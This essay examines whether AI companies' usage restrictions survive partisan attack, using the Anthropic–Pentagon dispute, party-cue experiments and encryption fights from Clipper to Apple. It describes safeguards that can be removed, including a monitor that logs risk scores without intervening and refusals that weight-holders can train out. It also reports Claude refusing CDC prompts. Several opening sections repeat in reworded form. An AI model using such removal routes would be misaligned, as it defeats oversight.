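# How partisan framing affects the durability of AI companies' safety restrictions

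## Usage restrictions, party labels and what it means for a restriction to last

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to remove all restrictions on military use of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Neither side disputes this account, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

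A usage restriction is a developer's rule against using its product for a stated purpose. No legislature passed these rules, and the company that wrote one can usually change it. They became a political issue as governments became important customers for AI and politicians began to identify some of the rules with one party. This raises the questions of whether a restriction can last once it carries a party label and, if it doesn't, whether the label or something else was the cause.

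Procurement pressure is a government's use of its buying power, or of penalties tied to it, to change a supplier's terms. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a product for any lawful purpose, whatever the supplier's own policy says. When Anthropic refused those terms, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which lets the government exclude it from contracts. Anthropic sued, in part on a retaliation claim, which alleged that the government had punished it for speech the First Amendment protects. The district court in San Francisco agreed in August 2026. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a Pentagon designation of Anthropic (ABC News, *Federal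 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). That ruling concerned a separate designation with its own legal basis, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Both sides have a serious argument that doesn't depend on party. The Pentagon argues that elected officials and their appointees decide how the country fights, and that no vendor should be able to veto their decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly accepted the first point but answered that Claude could not yet do certain things reliably, and that surveillance law predates what AI makes possible. The effect of party labels is hard to separate from the effect of these arguments.

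### Where a limit sits, and who can remove it

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests, or run filters alongside it that monitor traffic in real time and sometimes intervene. The developer can also write a usage policy that users accept, and it can negotiate promises into a contract with a particular customer.

Safety restrictions differ in who can remove them. Removing trained refusals requires further training, so the developer controls them as long as it keeps the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) private. Anyone with a copy of the weights can try to train the refusals out. Whoever runs the servers controls the filters. The developer can rewrite a usage policy at any time, and users can ignore it until someone notices. Neither party can change a contract alone, but a customer as large as the Pentagon can refuse to sign one that includes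 the restriction.

The important distinction is between technical and contractual limits. The developer builds a technical limit into the product or its hosting, while a contractual limit exists only as the customer's promise and cannot be enforced by technical means. Anthropic's commercial version of Claude has trained behaviour, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has less protection. Its monitoring safeguard records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy covering Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

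In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude when the model refused some of its prompts. The refusals stopped the agency's work without anyone invoking a contract, and Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement so that the agency could continue. A technical limit of this kind takes effect first and leaves the customer to ask the developer for relief, whereas a contractual limit lets the customer go ahead, and the developer must find out and object.

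Anthropic could not have enforced by technical means the two restrictions that set off the largest dispute yet over an AI company's terms. The Pentagon wanted a promise withdrawn. Relying on a promise can make a restriction less durable, because the supplier can drop it without re-engineering anything. It can also make the restriction more durable, because a customer with no plans to do the forbidden thing can easily accept it. A government that fights hard over such a promise is presumably fighting about who sets the terms as well as about the use itself.

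### Five things that can happen to a restriction

A restriction is durable if it keeps its substance under pressure. There are five outcomes to distinguish, and the Anthropic case alone includes an example of each, or at least an attempt at it.

- **Kept.** The bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans stayed in the Pentagon's usage policy throughout.
- **Narrowed.** By January 2026 that policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted, among other things, offensive cyber operations.
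- **Reworded to match existing law.** The Pentagon proposed replacing the company's restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses".
- **Dropped.** During the talks Anthropic agreed to eliminate most of the restrictions that remained.
- **Overridden.** Hegseth warned on February 24 that the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the name of national defence, to compel service without the restrictions. He chose the supply chain designation instead.

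Rewording is the easiest of these to miss. Suppose a company replaces "no mass surveillance of Americans" with "no unlawful mass surveillance of Americans". The company can still truthfully point to a sentence about surveillance, but the law already bound the customer, so the new sentence forbids nothing more. Anthropic's stated worry was that existing law had not been written with AI in mind. If that is right, the original restriction was valuable because it forbade surveillance that the law allowed, and adding "unlawful" removes that protection.

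A company may also keep a restriction but lose the customer it was meant to bind, who may then use another company's model for the restricted activity. Whether the restriction counts as durable depends on its purpose. It worked if the aim was to keep the company out of the activity, but if the aim was to prevent the activity altogether, whom it still binds matters more than whether its wording has changed.

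### How a party label could weaken a limit, or strengthen it

Partisan coding happens when the public and officials come to see a rule as belonging to one political party. The argument that it weakens restrictions has four linked steps.

A party cue is a leader's signal to supporters about which side of a question is theirs. Trump's February 27 post about terms of service gave a very clear cue, calling the people behind them "Leftwing nut jobs". Most people had no view on autonomous weapons policy, and supporters without one adopt the leader's. Punishing the firm then benefits officials in ways it would not have before, by pleasing voters and warning other suppliers. The district court concluded from the record that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". Rival companies also have a reason to keep their distance, because supporting the punished firm now hurts them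 politically as well as losing them business.

Each step can fail. Supporters may not follow the cue, officials may find that the punishment deprives them of a product they need, and rivals may side with the company because they could be next. The public also already has views on how AI should be governed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment from December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which respondents judged packages of policies whose features varied. They generally preferred safety to innovation, and public governance to self-regulation by companies. The preference for safety helps a developer that refuses a dangerous use, while the preference for public governance helps a government that asks why a company should be the one to decide. A politician can therefore make a respectable argument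 against a private restriction without opposing safety.

Why would a leader want to split the public over something on which it broadly agrees? Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, offers a formal answer. Let *p* be the share of the public that supports a policy, which passes if support exceeds one half. A leader can move support from *p* to *p′* at a cost that rises ever more steeply with the size of the move. The leader knows which policy looks best today but not which will look best tomorrow. Under these assumptions every move worth making satisfies

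|*p′* − ½| ≤ |*p* − ½|,

which says that the leader either leaves opinion alone or pushes it towards an even split. The reason is flexibility. If 80 percent of people want strict limits on military AI, a leader who later decides against limits must change a great many minds. If the figure is 51 percent, almost any nudge will do.

Kunievsky then adds a second leader with opposite aims who alternates in power with the first. An evenly split public now also has a drawback, because the rival can win it back just as easily. Both leaders therefore have a reason to push opinion into what Kunievsky calls "semi-lock" regions, where the other side would find it hard to overturn, and the net effect can be to increase or reduce division. The model leaves out companies and party loyalty, and party loyalty is what most needs explaining here. I would not rely heavily on the model, but it does show that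 attacking a popular restriction can be rational even for a leader with no settled view of the restriction.

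## Usage restrictions, party labels and what it means for a restriction to last

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to remove all restrictions on military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Neither side disputes this sequence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

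A usage restriction is a developer's rule against using its product for a stated purpose. No legislature passed these rules, and the company that wrote one can usually change it. They became a political issue as governments began to buy AI and politicians began to associate some of the rules with one party. This raises the questions of whether a restriction can last once it has a party label and, if it fails, whether the label or something else caused the failure.

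Governments can apply procurement pressure, using their buying power or penalties tied to it to change a supplier's terms. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a product for any lawful purpose, whatever the supplier's own policy says. When Anthropic refused those terms, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which lets the government exclude it from contracts. Anthropic sued, in part on a retaliation claim, which alleged that the government had punished it for speech the First Amendment protects. The district court in San Francisco agreed in August 2026. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals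 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). That ruling concerned a separate designation with its own legal basis, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Both sides have a serious argument that doesn't depend on party. The Pentagon argues that elected officials and their appointees decide how the country fights, and that no vendor should be able to veto their decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly accepted that military decisions belong to the department. He answered that Claude could not yet do certain things reliably, and that legislators wrote surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance can do. Party labels are added to these existing arguments, so their separate effect is hard to see.

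### Where a limit sits, and who can remove it

A developer can train a model to decline certain requests. It can also run filters alongside the model that monitor traffic in real time and sometimes intervene. It can write a usage policy that users accept, and it can negotiate promises in a contract with a particular customer.

Safety restrictions differ in who can remove them. Further training can remove trained refusals, so the developer controls them as long as it keeps the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) to itself. Anyone else with a copy of the weights can try to train the refusals out. Whoever runs the servers can switch off the filters. The developer can rewrite a usage policy at any time, and a user can ignore the policy until somebody notices. Both parties must agree to change a contract, but a customer as large as the Pentagon can refuse to sign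 it in the first place.

The important distinction is between technical limits, which the developer builds into the product or its hosting, and contractual limits, which are customer promises that the developer cannot enforce by technical means. Anthropic's commercial version of Claude has trained behaviour, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has less protection. Its monitoring safeguard records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy covering Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

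A technical limit, such as a model's refusal to answer, blocks the customer first, and the customer then has to ask the developer for relief, whereas under a contractual limit the customer can go ahead and the developer has to find out and object. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, without anyone having to invoke a contract. Anthropic heard of the problem and worked with its partners and the government until the agency could use the model for its work.

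The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over two restrictions that Anthropic could not have enforced. The Pentagon wanted a promise withdrawn. Relying on a promise can help or hurt durability, since a supplier can easily give one up without re-engineering anything, but a customer can also easily accept one if it has no plans to do the forbidden thing. A government that fights hard over a promise is presumably fighting about who sets the terms as well as about the use itself.

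### Five things that can happen to a restriction

A restriction is durable if it keeps its substance under pressure. Such pressure can lead to five distinct outcomes, and the Anthropic case alone includes an example of each, or at least an attempt at it.

- Kept: the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans stayed in the Pentagon's usage policy throughout.
- Narrowed: by January 2026 that policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted, among other things, offensive cyber operations.
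- Reworded to match existing law: the Pentagon proposed to replace the company's restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses".
- Dropped: during the talks Anthropic agreed to eliminate most of the restrictions that remained.
- Overridden: Hegseth warned on February 24 that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the name of national defence, to compel service without the restrictions. He chose the supply chain designation instead.

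Rewording is the easiest of these to miss. Suppose a company replaces "no mass surveillance of Americans" with "no unlawful mass surveillance of Americans". The company can still truthfully point to a sentence about surveillance in the document, but that sentence now forbids only what the law already did. If Amodei is right that existing law does not cover what AI makes possible, the original restriction was valuable only because it forbade mass surveillance that the law allowed, which the new wording no longer does.

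A company may keep a restriction's wording intact but lose the customer it bound, who can then use another company's model for the prohibited activity. Whether the restriction counts as durable depends on its purpose. It worked if the aim was to keep the company from taking part, but it may have achieved nothing if the aim was to prevent the activity altogether.

### How a party label could weaken a limit, or strengthen it

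Partisan coding is the process by which the public and officials come to see a rule as belonging to one political party. The argument that it weakens restrictions has four steps.

A leader first gives a party cue, a signal that tells supporters which side of a question is theirs. Trump gave a very clear one on February 27, when he posted about a company's terms of service and called the people behind them "Leftwing nut jobs". Supporters who had no view on autonomous weapons then adopt the leader's. This gives officials a new reason to punish the firm, because doing so now pleases voters as well as warning other suppliers. (The district court thought the warning was the purpose, and concluded that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".) Finally, rival companies have a reason to keep their distance, since supporting the punished firm would now hurt them politically,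 on top of any business they lost.

Each step can fail. Supporters may not follow. Officials may find that the punishment deprives them of a product they need. Rivals may decide that they could be next and side with the company being punished.

Party cues reach a public that already has opinions about AI governance. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey experiment from December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which respondents compared policy packages with varying features. People generally preferred safety to innovation and tended to prefer public governance to self-regulation by companies. The preference for safety helps a developer that refuses a dangerous use, but the preference for public governance helps a government that asks why a company should decide. A politician can therefore attack a private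 restriction with a respectable argument that does not require anyone to oppose safety.

Why would a leader want to split the public over something on which it broadly agrees? Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, offers a formal answer. Let *p* be the share of the public that supports a policy, which passes if support exceeds one half. A leader can move support from *p* to *p′* at a cost that rises ever more steeply with the size of the move. The leader knows which policy looks best today but not which will look best tomorrow. Under these assumptions every optimal move satisfies

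|*p′* − ½| ≤ |*p* − ½|,

so the leader either leaves opinion alone or pushes it towards an even split. The reason is flexibility. If 80 percent of people want strict limits on military AI, a leader who later decides against limits must change a great many minds. If the figure is 51 percent, almost any nudge will do.

Kunievsky then adds a second leader with opposite aims who alternates in power with the first. An evenly split public now also has a disadvantage for each leader, because the rival can win it back just as easily. Both leaders therefore have a reason to push opinion into "semi-lock" regions, where the other side would find it hard to overturn, and the net effect can be either more or less division. The model includes neither companies nor party loyalty, so it is weak evidence about AI companies' restrictions. It does show that a leader with no settled view of a popular restriction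 could still gain by attacking it.

The same attack could make the restriction harder to give up, because the other party's supporters also take cues from it. Customers who dislike the president may buy from the firm he attacked. Employees may stay because of the stand, and politicians in the opposing party may take up the cause and perhaps introduce a bill. If the company then backed down, it would lose the supporters the restriction had attracted.

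New consumers can replace an AI company's revenue from a lost government contract, but they are less help against an official who can bar other contractors from dealing with the company. A restriction that relies on one party's goodwill is also at risk if that party loses the next election.

### What experiments on party cues have found

Of the steps in the chain, experiments can most directly test whether supporters follow a cue. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. The lavish version offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps and help with housing, for up to eight years. The harsh version offered $250 a month and partial insurance, with a lifetime limit of eighteen months. Cohen paired each version with one of two party cues, telling students either that 95 percent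 of House Democrats and 10 percent of House Republicans backed the proposal, or the reverse. The participants, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives with strong views on welfare, rated the proposal from 1 to 7.

Liberals rated the policy 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. Whether the policy was harsh or lavish had no direct effect on either group's ratings. Liberals rated the harsh policy with Democratic backing (5.70) higher than the lavish policy with Republican backing (3.75).

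Cohen's second experiment, with 54 liberals, suggests that the students had probably read the policy. Without any party cue, they preferred the lavish policy to the harsh one, 4.75 to 3.31. When Democrats backed the harsh policy and Republicans the lavish one, they preferred the harsh policy, 5.00 to 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed the cue as readily as the rest. A third experiment found the opposite shift, from harsh to lavish, among 31 conservatives, who remembered as many details with the cue as without it.

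The fourth experiment comes closest to politics outside the laboratory. Cohen gave 49 liberals a report on a job training programme and told some of them that Democrats opposed it. Support was 3.67 among those who were told this, compared with 4.97 among the others. The students then wrote editorials that they believed would inform real policy. Of those who knew of the Democratic opposition, 71 percent wrote against the programme, while 76 percent of the others wrote in favour. Those who knew were also more likely to mention features such as menial work or low pay, and less likely to mention good training. Some versions of the report contained clear evidence that the programme worked, but students discounted those arguments even though they recognised them as strong.

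Students in the first experiment thought the party had influenced their view less than the details of the proposal had. They rated the party's influence at 3.25 out of 7 and that of the details at 5.71.

Cohen expected party influence to be strongest where the object is ambiguous and the party seems relevant to it. A ban on autonomous weapons in a software contract fits this description well, because one reader can see it as a safety rule and another as a private veto over the armed forces, and the text of the ban does not settle which it is. But Cohen studied small groups of students selected for their partisanship, and the policy they read about was new to them. In the first experiment, support from one's own party also always came with opposition from the other, so it cannot show whether participants were following their own party or reacting against the other. The argument that an attack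 rallies the other side depends on the second effect.

Liberal and conservative students alike also liked a policy better when its backers seemed to depart from their party's usual position, a result Cohen had not predicted. When Republicans backed them, the lavish policy scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. If this carries over to AI policy, a Republican senator who defends a limit on military AI helps it more than a Democrat who says the same thing.

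The apparent distance between the parties also matters. In 2013 James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus published an experiment on oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some young immigrants. They varied whether the parties looked polarised on the issue and how strong the arguments were, across 26 conditions, the smallest with 44 people. Participants rated the policy and the arguments on seven-point scales. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants moved towards their party's position, in rating both the policy and the arguments, only where the parties looked polarised. This is bad news for a developer that hopes to win support for a restriction on its merits, because once the parties have visibly taken sides, partisans also disagree about how good the arguments are.

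A little dissent within each party may help a restriction last. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, Bolsen, Druckman and Cook asked people about a 2007 energy law. They found that cross-partisan support for the law and a prompt to form an accurate opinion each changed how much people reasoned as partisans, but a consensus of both parties did not.

The evidence conflicts on what weakens party cues. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a newer study by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, who found that clear policy information weakened party cues while encouragement to think harder made no measurable difference. Cohen's students had plenty of policy information and still followed their party. Having to justify an opinion to somebody, as Bolsen and colleagues asked participants to do, may have more effect than general encouragement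 to reflect. Party cues appear to be strong, but their strength seems to vary with the setting, and researchers have not established why.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with Cohen's. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, by Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, used two structural reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found that voters' policy preferences shifted in response to reforms by their own parties. Because these policies were real and had consequences, the finding partly addresses the concern about invented ones.

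Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, tested whether a warning or a correction could undo the effect of a political attack on science. They studied 2,484 Americans' support for fracking and carbon nanotubes (tiny graphite tubes that can turn sunlight into electricity). Some participants read a favourable scientific finding, while others read the finding with a passage suggesting that politics colours scientific work and that it is unclear what to believe. Another group was warned to dismiss such claims before reading them, and another read a correction afterwards. The table gives the share of each group who supported the technology.

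| What participants read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| Scientific finding | 95% | 94% |
| Finding plus politicising passage | 4% | 17% |
| Warning, then finding and passage | 95% | 95% |
| Finding and passage, then correction | 20% | 32% |
| The same correction, with a prompt for accuracy | 85% | 76% |

In Bolsen and Druckman's experiment, a warning before the attack preserved nearly all the support, and a correction after it recovered rather little. This offers only indirect support for advising developers to explain their restrictions early, before a politician does it for them. Bolsen and Druckman use "politicisation" to mean casting doubt on a scientific consensus, and no party appears in their materials. Their warning could cite what scientists agree on, but there is no comparable consensus about which military uses a company should allow. They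 also caution that most participants knew next to nothing about either technology, so opinions moved more than one should expect on a familiar issue.

### Why some reforms outlast the coalition that passed them

Opinion helps keep a rule in place, but political scientists who study repeal tend to think other factors matter more. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed reforms in taxation, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement after their enactment. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes them as reforms for the general public that lacked the backing of powerful interest groups. Some of them eroded, and Patashnik argues that those that lasted replaced the old arrangement of interests around the policy with a new one.

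In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik said that a lasting policy builds a coalition with a stake in it, leads firms or consumers to make investments they cannot easily reverse, and weakens or divides its opponents. This takes time. He cites work by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that a federal programme has a roughly 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or killed in each of its first ten years, and that programmes that survive that decade are much safer. He also cites a study of repeals by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, which found that Congress is more likely to undo a law that one party passed alone than one that drew half its support from each party. He adds that once people see a policy as belonging to one party, members of the other find it hard to support, even if they once did.

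The factors that endanger a law also apply to a company's usage policy, but the factors that protect a law apply less well. Patashnik and Kent Weaver argue that a policy is in danger when its benefits are spread thinly over many people and its burdens fall heavily on a few. A ban on mass surveillance in a Pentagon contract fits this pattern, since it protects some 300 million people, few of whom know of it, and inconveniences one very large customer that follows it closely. The ban also lacks a law's protection against repeal, because a company can drop a usage restriction by editing a web page, without needing a majority in Congress.

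The idea of hard-to-reverse investments is more promising, and it separates technical limits from contractual ones. A company whose product gives it no key to customers' messages would have to rebuild the product to change course, and customers who chose it for that design would notice. A contractual promise creates no such obstacle unless people have made decisions that depend on it.

Patashnik also says that opinion polls taken when a policy is enacted are poor predictors of whether it lasts, and that organised groups matter more in the long run. If he is right, the party-cue experiments measure a real but secondary influence on how long a restriction lasts. A cue that sways a dozen procurement officers, investors or rival executives may affect a restriction more than one that sways millions of voters.

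### From voters to firms, and four rival explanations

None of these studies observed a company deciding whether to keep a rule. The experiments recorded what individuals said or wrote after a single reading, and no one risked losing a contract over their answers. Companies have few decision-makers, and they have lawyers to advise them and competitors and payrolls to consider. Patashnik's cases have real stakes, but they are public laws. At most, one can conclude from this work that a party label can change opinion quickly and that narrow support leaves a rule vulnerable. Determining whether either effect extends to the terms of an AI contract requires examining the history of actual restrictions.

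The effect of a party label is hard to isolate in that history because labels rarely come without other pressure. Trump's post both attached a party to Anthropic's policy and cut off the company's federal business, so whatever followed could be the effect of the label, the order or both. The Pentagon had also asked for the removal of all restrictions months before the post. Four other explanations need checking whenever a restriction gives way under apparent partisan attack.

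Apart from partisan labels, the most obvious explanation for a government rejecting a supplier's restrictions is a change of administration. New officials bring new priorities, and they might reject a supplier's terms even if nobody had called those terms left-wing or right-wing. In Anthropic's case, the timing counts against a simple version of this explanation, because the Trump administration itself awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, with both disputed restrictions in force. The party in power stayed the same after that, so something else changed.

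Whether a restriction lasts may depend more on the availability of substitutes than on anything a politician says. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives on February 24 that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns. A buyer in that position can press hard with little risk, and a competitor can then win the business by accepting terms that the first supplier refused. On this account, restrictions should last only where the product is hard to replace, whatever their party label. Yet at the same meeting Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, which would make little sense if Claude were easy to replace.

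Wartime urgency could also explain the pressure on restrictions. A military that is fighting, or expects to, has reason to resent any restriction on its tools, and the public may agree regardless of party. Hegseth spoke in these terms when he said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". If urgency is the cause, the pressure should fall on whichever restrictions get in the way of operations, ease when the danger passes, and come from administrations of either party.

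Commercial interest alone can explain why a company drops or keeps a restriction. A restriction costs a company sales, and the company may drop it because a market has opened up or because investors want growth. It may also keep the restriction because customers will pay for it. The more restrictions companies have abandoned when no party was attacking them, the less a party label is needed to explain why they abandoned others.

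## Encryption: a limit that both parties attacked and defended, 1993 to 2026

Technology companies and governments have fought over encryption since 1993, and the dispute has never become a contest between Democrats and Republicans. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An AI company's usage restriction limits what customers may do, but encryption limits what the maker can do for a government, since a company that holds no key to its customers' messages cannot hand one over. Encryption is therefore a good test of whether technical limits last longer than promises, and of how well a limit holds up when it isn't associated with either party.

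### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls well enough to defeat any wiretap of the time. The US government feared that criminals would buy it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it. In return the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices at more than $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the original. This was an early use of procurement pressure against a technical limit, and it worked on the first company the government tried. Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratories, recounts the episode in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

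The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Two phones with the chip encrypted each call with a new 80-bit session key. The chip's new feature was key escrow, an arrangement in which the government holds spare keys.

1. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent "unit key". The government split the unit key into two shares and gave one to each of two agencies. These were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Treasury, according to EPIC, a privacy group.
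2. At the start of a call the chip sent a 128-bit block, made up of its serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum for detecting errors (16 bits). A "family key" common to all the chips encrypted the whole block.
3. The receiving chip tested the block and would not decrypt the call unless the block passed.
4. Police with a wiretap order recorded the call and the block, then used the family key to read the serial number.
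5. Each agency released its share of the unit key. Combining the shares gave police the unit key, which unlocked the session key, which unlocked the call.

Blaze found the weakness in the third step in 1994, while experimenting with a related device that the NSA had supplied. The receiving chip had no access to the other chip's serial number or unit key, so it could test only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so someone who fed random blocks to a chip would find one that passed after about that many tries. That block would contain nothing the police could use, so the user would get the NSA's strong cipher without government access.

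NIST (1994) replied that key escrow still met its basic objective of allowing both secure communication and lawful wiretaps, and that private use was voluntary. Voluntary use was also a problem for the policy, because criminals could choose other encryption.

The flaw made the front page of the New York Times, but it probably didn't decide the outcome, since the government was still pursuing escrow in 1997. Blaze thinks the policy would have failed anyway, because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper required a dedicated chip, and because a central store of keys would have tempted thieves.

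### Why the government gave up on escrow

The government's leverage came from export controls. American firms could sell strong encryption at home, but the law classed it as a munition and required a licence to sell it abroad. Many firms didn't want to make two versions, so they sold the weaker one everywhere. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let firms export 56-bit encryption for two years, up from 40 bits, if they committed to "key recovery". Under this revised scheme, trusted private parties would hold the spare keys. A brute-force attack on 56-bit encryption has to search 65,536 times as many keys as one on 40-bit encryption.

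Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and the encryption firm RSA, formed an alliance to develop such products, and it grew to more than fifty members. It is unclear how many of them intended to deliver the products. Within a year, RSA's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, wrote in the New York Times that key recovery was like handing the government the keys to everyone's personal and professional lives.

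Jarvis and Martin write in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that the deciding factor was industry's argument that escrow would drive away foreign customers. A trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in 1993, against 133 American ones. Foreign buyers had little reason to choose a product if the US government held a key to it. In 1997, neither the European Commission nor the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, would back escrow. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the Clinton administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". By the end of the decade, the government had relaxed the export rules.

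Jarvis and Martin base this on interviews with eleven participants, conducted more than twenty years after the events. Several had worked for industry or campaign groups. But Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the start of the dispute, broadly agrees with them although he was on the losing side. Baker, who remarked that "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies", also thinks that nobody examined the commercial argument closely and that some form of escrow might have sold abroad.

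Companies campaigned in alliance with privacy activists, technical experts and politicians from both parties, according to Danielle Kehl, a policy analyst quoted in Inside Sources' *The Battle Over Encryption Backdoors Started in the 90s* (2015). Some of the industry's strongest supporters in Congress represented rural areas, where they expected the internet to make up for distance. Time (1994) reported a poll of 1,000 Americans in which 80 percent opposed the Clipper chip after hearing what it was. Baker doubts that privacy campaigners could have won without industry, but thinks that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins".

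The campaigners also had some support in the courts. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that encryption source code was speech under the First Amendment, though a judge in Washington, D.C., had dismissed a similar challenge the month before. The NSA's Richard George thought such rulings were the main reason the policy collapsed. But McConnell recalled that the papers his committee sent to the president never mentioned the rulings as relevant, which makes it hard to give them much weight.

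### The San Bernardino iPhone

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered a work iPhone that the county had issued to Farook, but could not get past the passcode. On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to the exercise of their jurisdiction.

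Apple did not have the passcode, so the order required it to write a new version of its operating system. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it imposed delays between guesses. The new version would switch off both protections and let the FBI submit guesses electronically. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values, so ten guesses cover only one in a thousand, but a computer with no limit on guesses can soon try them all. The FBI could not write the software itself because an iPhone runs only an operating system that carries Apple's digital signature.

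The Justice Department argued that it wanted help with a single phone, whose user was dead and whose owner had consented to the search. Apple answered that the software would endanger other iPhones, and that if a court could order the company to create it, courts could issue similar orders in the future.

On February 19 Donald Trump, then a leading candidate for the Republican nomination, called for a boycott of Apple until it complied. Apple was fighting a Democratic administration in court, so supporters of either party who looked to their leaders for a cue would have found prominent figures on the FBI's side.

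Republican and Democratic members of the public held similar views. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016) found that 51 percent of 1,002 adults thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 percent thought it should not. Support for unlocking was 56 percent among Republicans and 55 percent among Democrats. Independents were more divided, with 45 percent in favor and 42 percent against. Even iPhone owners leaned towards unlocking, by 47 percent to 43, according to MarTech's *Pew Survey*.

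The poll ran from February 18 to 21, and the boycott call came on its second day, so the results are of little use in judging the call's effect. The poll's wording also drew criticism. WGBH's *Poll* (2016) pointed out that Pew asked whether Apple should "unlock" the phone, when the court had asked for help in bypassing the erase function. A Wall Street Journal and NBC News poll that Fortune (2016) reported in March found 42 percent for cooperation and 47 percent against. In the same poll, 57 percent of Republican voters worried that the government wasn't doing enough for national security, while 50 percent of Democrats worried that it would go too far and invade people's privacy. Party leaders could have built a partisan split on that difference, but they did not take opposing sides on this case. The result fits the experiment by Druckman and colleagues, in which party cues worked only when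 the parties were visibly polarised.

The case ended without a ruling on appeal. The government asked to postpone a hearing due on March 22 and withdrew on March 28, saying it had got into the phone. It reportedly had help from an outside party that exploited a technical vulnerability. Apple never had to write the software, though a majority in each party had told Pew that the company should unlock the phone. But the FBI still got in, because somebody else could break the phone's protection without Apple's consent.

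### Britain's order to Apple

The next major demand came from the British government, which in January 2025 gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple holds the keys to a user's backups and photos unless the user turns the setting on. Then only the user's own devices hold the keys, and Apple cannot read the data even under a court order.

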